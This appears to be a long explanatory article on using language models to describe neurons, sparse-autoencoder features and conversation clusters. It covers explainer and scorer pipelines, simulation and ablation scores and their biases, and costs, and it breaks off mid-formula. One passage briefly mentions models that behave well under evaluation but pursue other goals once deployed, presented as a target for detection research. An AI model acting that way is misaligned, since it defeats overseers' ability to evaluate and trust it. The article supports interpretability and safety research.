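# Automated interpretation of neurons, features and data clusters with language models

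## What is explained, and the procedure all the methods share

Automated interpretation uses a language model to write short descriptions of things too numerous for people to examine themselves. Usually these are single neurons in another neural network, or patterns across many neurons. They can also be sets of texts, such as a few hundred chatbot conversations that a computer has grouped together. The description is often a phrase, like "legal clauses". Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In their survey of that field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Since 2023, language models have done much of the inspecting.

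### Neurons and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Most layers contain a block called a feed-forward network (or MLP), whose intermediate values are computed by neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

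A block with 512 neurons therefore yields 512 numbers per token, a list researchers call an activation vector. The subject model is the model whose internals they want to explain. To find out what one neuron does, they can run a large body of text through the subject model and read the excerpts where the neuron's activation is highest.

Sometimes a clear theme appears, but often there are several. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers). A neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Any short description of such a neuron will either leave out part of its activity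 or be too broad to be informative.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Barez and colleagues still list as a hypothesis. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more things than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement of one is also affected by others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, explain why this overlap is useful only when each thing is rare. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear together, so a network loses little when they share neurons.

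Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even orthogonal feature directions produce polysemantic neurons if they are not aligned with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues show that training can also favour a polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss. In their example, a model with a single on/off neuron predicts the next token in four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

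### Sparse autoencoders

Whatever the cause, many researchers responded by giving up the neuron as the thing to explain. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite the subject model's activation vectors as sums of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Here x is the activation vector on one token, a list of n numbers. Each d_j is a direction, also a list of n numbers, and is the same for every token. The dictionary holds m directions, where m is larger than n. The coefficient z_j is the amount of direction j in x. It is never negative, and for most j it is zero. In practice the sum also includes a constant vector, the bias. Each item in the dictionary is a feature, and z_j is that feature's activation. Many papers say "latent" instead of "feature". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent" because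 it distinguishes what the autoencoder has learned from the concepts that the subject model supposedly uses.

An encoder computes the z_j from x with a matrix of weights and a function that sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term matters because, with more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to build the same vector, and nearly all of them would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers hope that the sparse ones can be interpreted.

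Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, and the one they studied most had 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script. They found only one neuron with any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Someone reading through the neurons' examples would probably have missed the response to Arabic.

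However, accurate reconstruction does not prove that an autoencoder has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, some far rarer than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the vectors. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. It seems safest to treat a feature as a candidate, a quantity that researchers can compute on every token and then try to describe.

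Features and neurons can be described in the same way because each gives one number per token. The word "unit" covers both, along with any other direction in activation space that researchers read as one number per token.

### Too many to label by hand

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). Sparse autoencoders add many more units to explain, because each one has more features than its input has dimensions and researchers train them at many places in a model. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained single dictionaries of up to about a million features for the next generation of models, Gemma 3. Neuronpedia, an open platform for browsing such collections,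 now lets users search over 50 million features and other directions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate that covering an open model with 70 billion parameters or more could mean explaining hundreds of millions of features, if not billions.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one member of the team rated 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. At a minute each, the 30 million features for Gemma 2 would take one person about 250 working years.

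### The procedure

The automated methods differ in many details, but they share a skeleton of four steps.

1. Choose a unit, or a group of texts.
2. Select examples. For a unit these are exemplars, excerpts on which it is active, often with the active tokens marked. For a group they are a sample of its members.
3. Give the examples to a language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short text saying what they have in common. This text is the explanation.
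4. Test the explanation on new cases. Typically a second model, the scorer, receives the explanation but not the answers, and predicts which unseen texts activate the unit or belong to the group.

The fourth step matters most because a fluent model can produce a plausible theme for almost any handful of excerpts, even randomly chosen ones. If an explanation reads well, that is therefore hardly any evidence that it is correct.

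Feldhus and Kopf illustrate the process for a neuron with three excerpts that strongly activate it. One begins "My strongest childhood memories are", another mentions a deep appreciation for the power of science, and the third is about the most rewarding aspects of a career. The explainer outputs "Personal experiences or opinions", but "reflective writing in the first person" would fit the same excerpts about as well. Telling the two explanations apart requires new text, such as a blunt opinion about a restaurant, which fits only the first. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this procedure to every neuron in GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

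In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described a feature as words for positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The scorer then reads new sentences and should answer yes for one about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

These methods can also explain a cluster of conversations, where examples are grouped by similarity rather than selected by a network's activations. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that groups millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude so that nobody has to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how such summaries can leak private information, outlines the process. A model first extracts an attribute from each conversation, such as what the user asked for. An algorithm then groups similar conversations, and a model summarises each cluster. For a cluster of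 a few hundred requests to improve a cover letter, the description might be "help with job application letters". A natural test is whether a scorer given only that phrase can tell the cluster's other members from conversations outside it.

In all of these cases, a low score can mean either that the explainer missed the pattern or that there is no single pattern to find. The second can happen because the neuron is polysemantic or because the algorithm grouped unlike conversations together.

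### Three claims a description may make

Descriptions that look alike do not all describe the same kind of thing. When OpenAI released the GPT-2 explanations, it gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Full stops" would be a correct description in both cases, but it would not explain the neuron's function.

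That description is a claim about which inputs a unit responds to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives the strict reading, on which the unit activates on all and only the texts that the explanation picks out. A unit can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The "only" condition therefore holds rather well, at least when the feature is strongly active, but the "all" condition fails because the feature does not activate on the common prefix "al-", which activates a different feature.

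Claims about output concern what a unit causes the subject model to do, and the evidence for them has to come from intervention. Researchers set the unit to zero, or force it to a high value, and measure how the model's predictions change. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it, the score for "s" as the next token fell the most, so the feature has a simple description for both its input and its output. Other features have a simple description only for their output. Paulo and colleagues report one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have nothing simple in common. Still other features have a simple description only for their input. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, so it can pick up a regularity in the text that later layers never use, and Shi and colleagues warn that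 a feature with a good verbal description need not play any part in the network's computation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore evaluates each description against both inputs and outputs.

The third claim is about what a group of texts has in common. There is no unit to switch off, so the question of cause does not arise. A cluster description can be true but too broad to be useful. For example, "requests for help with writing" fits every conversation in the cover-letter cluster, but it also fits many outside it. A good description fits the cluster's members and excludes other texts, so testing it requires texts from outside the cluster as well.

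### Forerunners in vision

Researchers on image models automated neuron labelling years before anyone did so for language models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with a fixed list of more than a thousand visual concepts and a set of images in which annotators had marked where most of them appear. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured the overlap with each concept, dividing the area they shared by the total area covered by either. They labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped most, provided the overlap exceeded 0.04. When they randomly rotated a layer's axes, which preserves all of its information, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is decent evidence that individual neurons in those networks were not an arbitrary choice of what to label. The method's weakness is its fixed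 list, because a unit that responds clearly to something not on the list still scores badly. Many of the listed concepts also went unmatched, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter matched any unit.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which replaced the list with free text. MILAN represents a neuron by E, the set of 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d that maximises log p(d | E) − log p(d). The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe those regions that way. Subtracting the second term penalises stock phrases that people would use for any neuron. MILAN could produce labels that a fixed list was unlikely to include, such as "splashes of water", and on one network its agreement with human descriptions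 was 0.38, against 0.24 for network dissection. It learned both probabilities from 60,000 captions that people had written for 20,000 units, and *CoSy* (2024) argues that this dependence on a curated dataset limits its use elsewhere. A general-purpose language model can describe what a set of excerpts has in common without such a dataset, and by 2023 Bills and colleagues were using GPT-4 to do this.

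## Explaining a neuron and simulating it from the explanation

Bills and colleagues published their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons in May 2023, and much of the later work on describing neurons and features starts from their method. The method uses language models in three roles. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the subject model. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, served separately as the explainer and the scorer. Many papers call the scorer a simulator because it has to imitate the neuron token by token, using only the explanation and the text.

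### From activations to an explanation

The researchers first ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Accounts of the numbers differ. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 for each neuron used to generate its explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, with only the top five shown to GPT-4. The figures of 20 and five could both be right if OpenAI kept 20 excerpts per neuron and showed GPT-4 five, since the later test also needs strongly activating excerpts that the explainer has not seen. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), showing GPT-4 more than five excerpts brought no significant gain,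 and including tokens with weaker activations lowered the scores.

GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list, with a token, a tab and the neuron's activation on that token on each line. Raw activations have no natural scale, so the researchers converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same scale, on which negative values become 0 and the neuron's maximum becomes 10. (GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, so their activations can be slightly negative.) If a neuron's maximum is 6.0, an activation of 3.0 becomes 5. For a neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't", the list for "please don't stop now" would have 10 beside "stop" and 0 beside every other token.

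This format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and Lee and colleagues point out that the constant interruptions also make it hard for a person to follow. The prompt included a few solved examples for other neurons, and GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase to explain the new one. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces the result for neuron 131 in layer 5, which GPT-4 explained as responding to citations. One of the excerpts contains a chapter and verse reference to the *Testament of Moses*.

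### Predicting the activations

In the next step, the scorer receives the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues did not simply take the number that GPT-4 considered most likely. They took the probability p_t(k) that GPT-4 gave to each number k at token t, and computed the average:

s_t = Σ_k k · p_t(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

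If GPT-4 gives a probability of 60% to 10 and 40% to 0, the simulated activation is their weighted average, 6. This average reflects some of the scorer's uncertainty, but computing it requires access to the probabilities. Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker scorer because OpenAI's public interface did not provide them for GPT-4.

Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that GPT-4 predicted each activation from the text up to that point. This restriction is fair because GPT-2 also computes a neuron's activation on a token without access to later tokens.

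The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a_t and the simulated ones s_t:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[ Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² ]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all the tokens of all the test excerpts together. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the score, so a scorer that always predicts half the true activation gets a perfect score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study from July 2026, still used this score, with Google's Gemini Flash making the predictions.

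GPT-4 could have written explanations that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict the activations but meant little to people. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations.

### Which excerpts to test on

Most neurons activate rarely, so a neuron may not activate at all in a handful of random excerpts. The correlation is then undefined, because the true activations do not vary. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" test sets, which combine excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with excerpts chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports five excerpts of each kind, with 64 tokens per excerpt, for a total of 640 tokens. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for using these sets, which is that a short explanation of a polysemantic neuron may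 still fit its strongest activations.

An explanation can be much too broad and still score well on these test sets. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron from the 2023 project that activated on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score.

In a simplified example, a unit activates only on "stop" after "don't", always with strength 1, and the explanation is "the word stop". The test has ten tokens, one of which is a "stop" after "don't". If the other nine include no "stop", the scorer predicts 1 on the right token and 0 elsewhere, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1.0.

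Now suppose that two of the other nine tokens are "stop" without "don't". The scorer predicts 1 on these as well, so ā = 0.1 and s̄ = 0.3. The numerator is 1 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The two sums under the root are 0.9 and 2.1, so r = 0.7 / √1.89 ≈ 0.51. Only the test text has changed from the previous case, since the explanation and the unit are the same.

The penalty is smaller in a set of realistic size. The last column below assumes 640 tokens with five true activations, one in each of the top excerpts.

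| Bare "stop"s in the test text | Score with 10 tokens, 1 true activation | Score with 640 tokens, 5 true activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The explanation would score above 0.8 even with two false predictions, and in practice there would usually be none. If a fraction p of the excerpts in the corpus contain a bare "stop", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If p is 1%, the random half of the test would contain no bare "stop" about 95% of the time. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes this argument with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001".

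Gao and colleagues conclude that the score depends disproportionately on recall, the share of the unit's activations that the explanation covers, and much less on precision, the share of predicted activations that occur. They add that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

The imbalance comes from the test set rather than the correlation formula. Half of the excerpts are chosen because the unit activates on them, and hardly any are chosen because an overly broad explanation would wrongly include them. When activations are rare and all of equal strength, r is approximately √(precision × recall), so a loss of precision lowers it as much as an equal loss of recall.

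*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives evidence for this, partly from an image classifier. One of its checks makes a unit's concept too broad by adding wrong labels, then measures how often the score falls. Across six settings, correlation over an ordinary sample fell in 99% to 100% of cases. With top-and-random samples, it fell in 93% to 94% of cases in two settings but only about half in the other four, no better than chance.

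Top-and-random sets also reward both finding the right tokens within an excerpt and simply predicting higher activations throughout the top excerpts than in the random ones. Chen measured how high a score the second skill alone could produce on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation on all of its tokens gave a mean score of 0.288, whereas GPT-4's simulations had averaged 0.160. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because the averages came from the true activations, but it suggests that a vague explanation such as "legal text" could get a respectable score without identifying a single token correctly.

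### Putting the simulated neuron back into the model

Correlation also leaves out how much an error matters to the subject model. A wrong prediction on one token may concern an activation that strongly affects GPT-2's output, while on another token the activation may make hardly any difference. Bills and colleagues proposed a second measure, the ablation score, to take account of this. They let GPT-2 XL process a text with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and compare its predictions of the next token with its normal predictions:

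ablation score = 1 − E_x[ D( m(x, n = s(x)), m(x) ) ] / E_x[ D( m(x, n = μ), m(x) ) ]

In this formula, m(x) is the subject model's probabilities for the next token at each position in text x. The term m(x, n = s(x)) is the same probabilities when neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, s(x), and m(x, n = μ) is the probabilities when the neuron is fixed at its average activation, μ. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over positions, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. E_x is the average over texts.

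The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, 0 if it changes them as much as fixing the neuron at its average does, and negative if it changes them more. For example, if fixing the neuron at its average shifts the predictions by 0.010 and the simulation shifts them by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6.

Unlike correlation, this score depends on scale, so the researchers must first convert each simulated value s from the 0–10 scale to the neuron's own units, as c·s + d. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that Bills and colleagues based c and d on the correlation between true and simulated activations. Choosing c and d to maximize the ablation score itself gave noticeably better results but took more computing.

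Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute because the subject model has to run again with each neuron's simulated values. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that instead. Gao and colleagues later tried a version of ablation scoring that needs less compute on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Their explanations were word patterns with gaps, which a computer can match without a language model. They replaced the features' activations with values simulated from these patterns and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting text. They think such a measure weighs precision and recall properly. A false activation on a bare "stop" would then count against an explanation according to how much it disturbs the model's output.

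Even a perfect ablation score would support only a description of the neuron's inputs, not a claim about how the neuron affects the output.

### What GPT-4 could explain in 2023

Few of the explanations scored well. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of 0.15 across all of GPT-2 XL's neurons. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700. Either count is well under 1% of the total. *Rigorously Assessing* also found high error rates when it tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations on new sentences, even though a score this high was supposed to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

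The low average was probably only partly due to a poor scorer. Chen gave GPT-4's old explanations for 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. The mean score rose from 0.160 to 0.197. Chen did not try a current frontier language model, which might do better. Still, the small gain suggests that most of the shortfall came from the explanations, or from neurons that no short phrase can describe.

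Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also fell sharply for larger subject models, and OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. This was discouraging because OpenAI eventually wanted to use the method on its largest models.

For comparison, Bills and colleagues built a lookup table that predicted a neuron's average activation for each token, regardless of context. This works for a neuron that responds to one particular word, but not for one whose response depends on the surrounding sentence. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, used comparisons with token-based predictions to find less obvious neurons, including some that respond to similes.

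More capable explainers produced better explanations, though the improvement was slow. Human contractors still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Larger scorers also did better than smaller ones but did not reach human performance. These comparisons apply to models from early 2023. By July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that explanations from language models were similar to those from people. However, it studied sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, and the human explanations came from one researcher who worked on 35 features.

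EleutherAI also estimated the cost of simulation. Testing an explanation on five excerpts took about 24,000 prompt tokens. Scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000, compared with $2,540 for the yes-or-no tests that the group preferred.

### Revising an explanation with counterexamples

Bills and colleagues found several ways to raise the scores, including having GPT-4 revise its first explanation. GPT-4 proposed texts that might be counterexamples, the researchers ran them through the subject model, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the activations. For the explanation "the word stop", it might propose "the bus stop was empty" and "please stop the car". The neuron would stay at zero on both, so GPT-4 would have good reason to narrow the explanation to "stop" after "don't".

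The top excerpts cannot supply this evidence, since every "stop" in them may well follow "don't". However, the simulation score often doesn't reflect the improvement. If the test set contains no "stop" without "don't" before it, the broad and narrow explanations both score 1.0, so the score gives no reason to prefer the better one.

Later researchers have looked for harder counterexamples. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, because these are the most likely to show that an explanation is too broad.

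### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

The researchers also tried changing what they were explaining. Using subject models with different activation functions improved the scores, but required training new models. Without retraining GPT-2 XL, they also looked for directions in its activations that are easier to describe than single neurons. A direction v is a list of weights, and its activation on token t is the weighted sum v · x_t, where x_t is the layer's activation vector. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

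The search starts with a random direction v and alternates between two steps. In the first, GPT-4 explains the direction from its top excerpts and simulates its activations, just as for a neuron. In the second, the researchers hold the simulated activations s_t fixed and adjust v to increase the correlation between v · x_t and s_t. With s_t fixed, this correlation is a smooth function of the weights in v, so they can use its gradient to decide how to change each weight. The new direction has somewhat different top excerpts, so GPT-4 explains it again and the cycle repeats.

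In layer 10, the directions found in this way had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the new average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method explained. So despite the low scores for neurons, GPT-4 could explain some directions in GPT-2 well, at least in this layer.

But the comparison is biased in favor of the directions, because the search altered each one until it matched what GPT-4 had written about it, whereas the neurons were fixed in advance. A direction has many adjustable weights, so if a layer's activations contain information about citations or French text, some weighted sum will probably track it, whether or not GPT-2 uses that sum. A sparse autoencoder avoids this particular circularity because it learns its directions from the activations alone, before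 anyone tries to describe them.

### The limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI listed several limits when it released the explanations. Neurons may be polysemantic, or may respond to a single concept that people have no word for. The explanations also leave out neurons' effects on the output, and the method needs a lot of computing.

Even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on text unlike the training data, because it describes a correlation between the neuron's activity and features of ordinary text without giving the mechanism that produces it. This is a serious limit for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

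OpenAI hoped methods like this would eventually help detect models that behave well under evaluation but would pursue other goals once in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes a problem the researchers raised. They used a strong model to explain a much weaker one, and it may be unclear whether the strong model is trustworthy. They hoped smaller models, which people had better reason to trust, could write the explanations instead. Their results suggested this would be hard, because weaker explainers wrote worse explanations and larger subject models were harder to explain.

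## Choosing the examples and writing better explanations

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few of the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron, and their basic method asked for an explanation once. This set-up, rather than the neurons, probably caused some of the low scores. Later researchers have changed nearly every part of it, including the text they search for examples and whether the explainer can run experiments before giving its final explanation.

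### Where the excerpts come from

A pipeline can only explain units that activate somewhere in the text it processes. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in stretches of 256 tokens, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the share that never activated fell to 5%. With 256-token stretches from a corpus closer to the autoencoders' training data, it fell to 1%. Inactive features were less of a problem in smaller autoencoders with 16,000 features, which suggests that some of the extra features in the large ones are specific to their training data.

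The corpus also determines which of a unit's responses the explainer is shown. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explained the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research group Transluce. Because this is a chat model, they combined web pages with a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The model's neurons can have strongly negative activations, so they collected the most positive and the most negative excerpts separately and wrote an explanation for each set. One neuron's most negative excerpts are about the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones include "east coast" and "eastern Sierra". A single set of top exemplars would have shown only one of these two patterns.

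Excerpts are usually short. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens, and Choi and colleagues used 65 plus a fixed opening that the chat format requires. Paulo and colleagues also tried other lengths and found little effect on the scores, which is reassuring for units that respond to nearby text. But if a feature activates at the end of a long paragraph because of a name at the start, a 32-token excerpt omits the name, and tests on equally short excerpts would not reveal the omission. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on such features and leave them for later work.

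### The strongest examples or the whole range

Choi and colleagues, like Bills and colleagues, showed the explainer only the excerpts with the highest activations. If a feature is active in 20,000 excerpts, the top 40 are 0.2% of them, and they may share something that the rest lack.

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples for each feature: taking only the strongest excerpts, drawing at random from all the excerpts that activate the feature, and sampling from each tenth of the activation range. The last two scored almost the same, which makes sense because a random draw of 40 contains four from each tenth on average. Both scored higher than using only the strongest excerpts.

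The test included ten excerpts from every tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from top exemplars were better at rejecting text that does not activate the feature, but they missed more text that activates it weakly. Explanations written from the whole range also lost accuracy on weak activations, but less. A test on only the strongest excerpts would not have shown this difference.

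An explanation based only on a feature's strongest excerpts can be too narrow. An explainer that saw only the strongest excerpts for one feature described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it saw excerpts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. A scorer judging which excerpts activate the feature (detection) was correct in 93% of cases with the broader explanation and 74% with the narrower one. The feature apparently responds partly to a string of letters, although its strongest excerpts made it look like a concept.

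Sampling the whole range is the better default, but it can produce a worse explanation for some features. For one feature, the top exemplars led to an explanation about food, eating and leftovers, with a detection accuracy of 89%. With examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words of possession, and accuracy dropped to 54%, barely better than guessing. The weaker activations seem to have obscured a pattern that was clear in the top exemplars.

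### Marking the active tokens and choosing the explainer

The prompt also has to show the explainer where in each excerpt the unit is active. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tokens with a number beside each one. Choi and colleagues left the text intact and put double braces around the tokens with the highest activations, adjusting the threshold so that each prompt had at least three marked tokens. Explanations written from marked text got higher simulation scores than those written from the list. Choi and colleagues had trained their scorer on explanations written from marked text, which could have favoured their format, so they repeated the comparison on 100 neurons with a scorer that had no such training, and marked text still did better.

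Paulo and colleagues marked the tokens and also listed their activations after the excerpt. One solved example in their prompt marks the idiom "over the moon" and lists activations of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon" below it. They measured how much this and other choices mattered, using several hundred features of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores for detection and for fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones.

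| Explainer and prompt | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, tokens marked and activations listed | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| The same, without the list of activations | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The same, with reasoning steps before the answer | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Differences of 0.01 are too small to mean much. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86, so scores depended far more on the feature than on the wording of the prompt. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter explainer with the 70-billion one improved scores more clearly, but the gains seemed to level off after that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than the 70B model, although Paulo and colleagues had developed their prompts with Llama and thought Claude might do better with prompts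 written for it. EleutherAI put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $8,500 with Claude and $1,300 with Llama 3.1.

All of these scores are for a single attempt at each explanation. Asking again costs little, and the answers can differ widely.

### Many candidates and a trained scorer

For one neuron in Llama's last layer, Choi and colleagues show five explanations from the same explainer. Four mention things such as technical terms, capital letters and stability, and score between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scores 0.86. A single attempt would have scored 0.25 on average, so the main task is to recognise the good explanation.

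One method has the explainer write many candidate explanations, scores each by simulation on new excerpts and keeps the best. To vary the candidates, the researchers changed the prompt each time, showing 10 to 20 of the neuron's top exemplars and one solved example picked at random. Scores fell when they showed more solved examples or asked the explainer to reason in steps. They suspect that both changes made the candidates too similar.

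Scoring the explanations required a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons of this kind, and each had 25 candidate explanations for its positive side and 25 for its negative side, so there were nearly 23 million to test. A prompted model has to be large to simulate a neuron well, and its prompt is long. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small simulator by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on this one task. In one training example, the explanation is about due dates and deadlines, and the excerpt is "Submissions are due September 1st".

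Ideally the simulator would have learned from accurate explanations, but the researchers were building it to find those, so they trained it in two rounds. The first version learned from randomly chosen candidate explanations for about 2,100 neurons, and most of these explanations were presumably mediocre. The researchers then used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained the second version on the top-ranked ones.

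They then used distillation to train the explainer to produce good candidates more often. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it to produce the winning one directly from the exemplars. The fine-tuned model wrote the 25 candidates for each side of every neuron in the public database. They also used its explanations for 8,000 neurons to train an explainer with 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Anyone can run this last explainer without paying OpenAI, but it was not used to create the database.

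The whole database cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. Three quarters of that paid for GPT-4o-mini, which read about 2,200 tokens for each candidate. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing one explanation for each of a million features costs $200, about 230 times less per unit.

#### What more candidates buy

The average score of the best candidate rises with the number of candidates, k, along a power law that levels off:

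average score of the best ≈ s_max − a · k^(−b)

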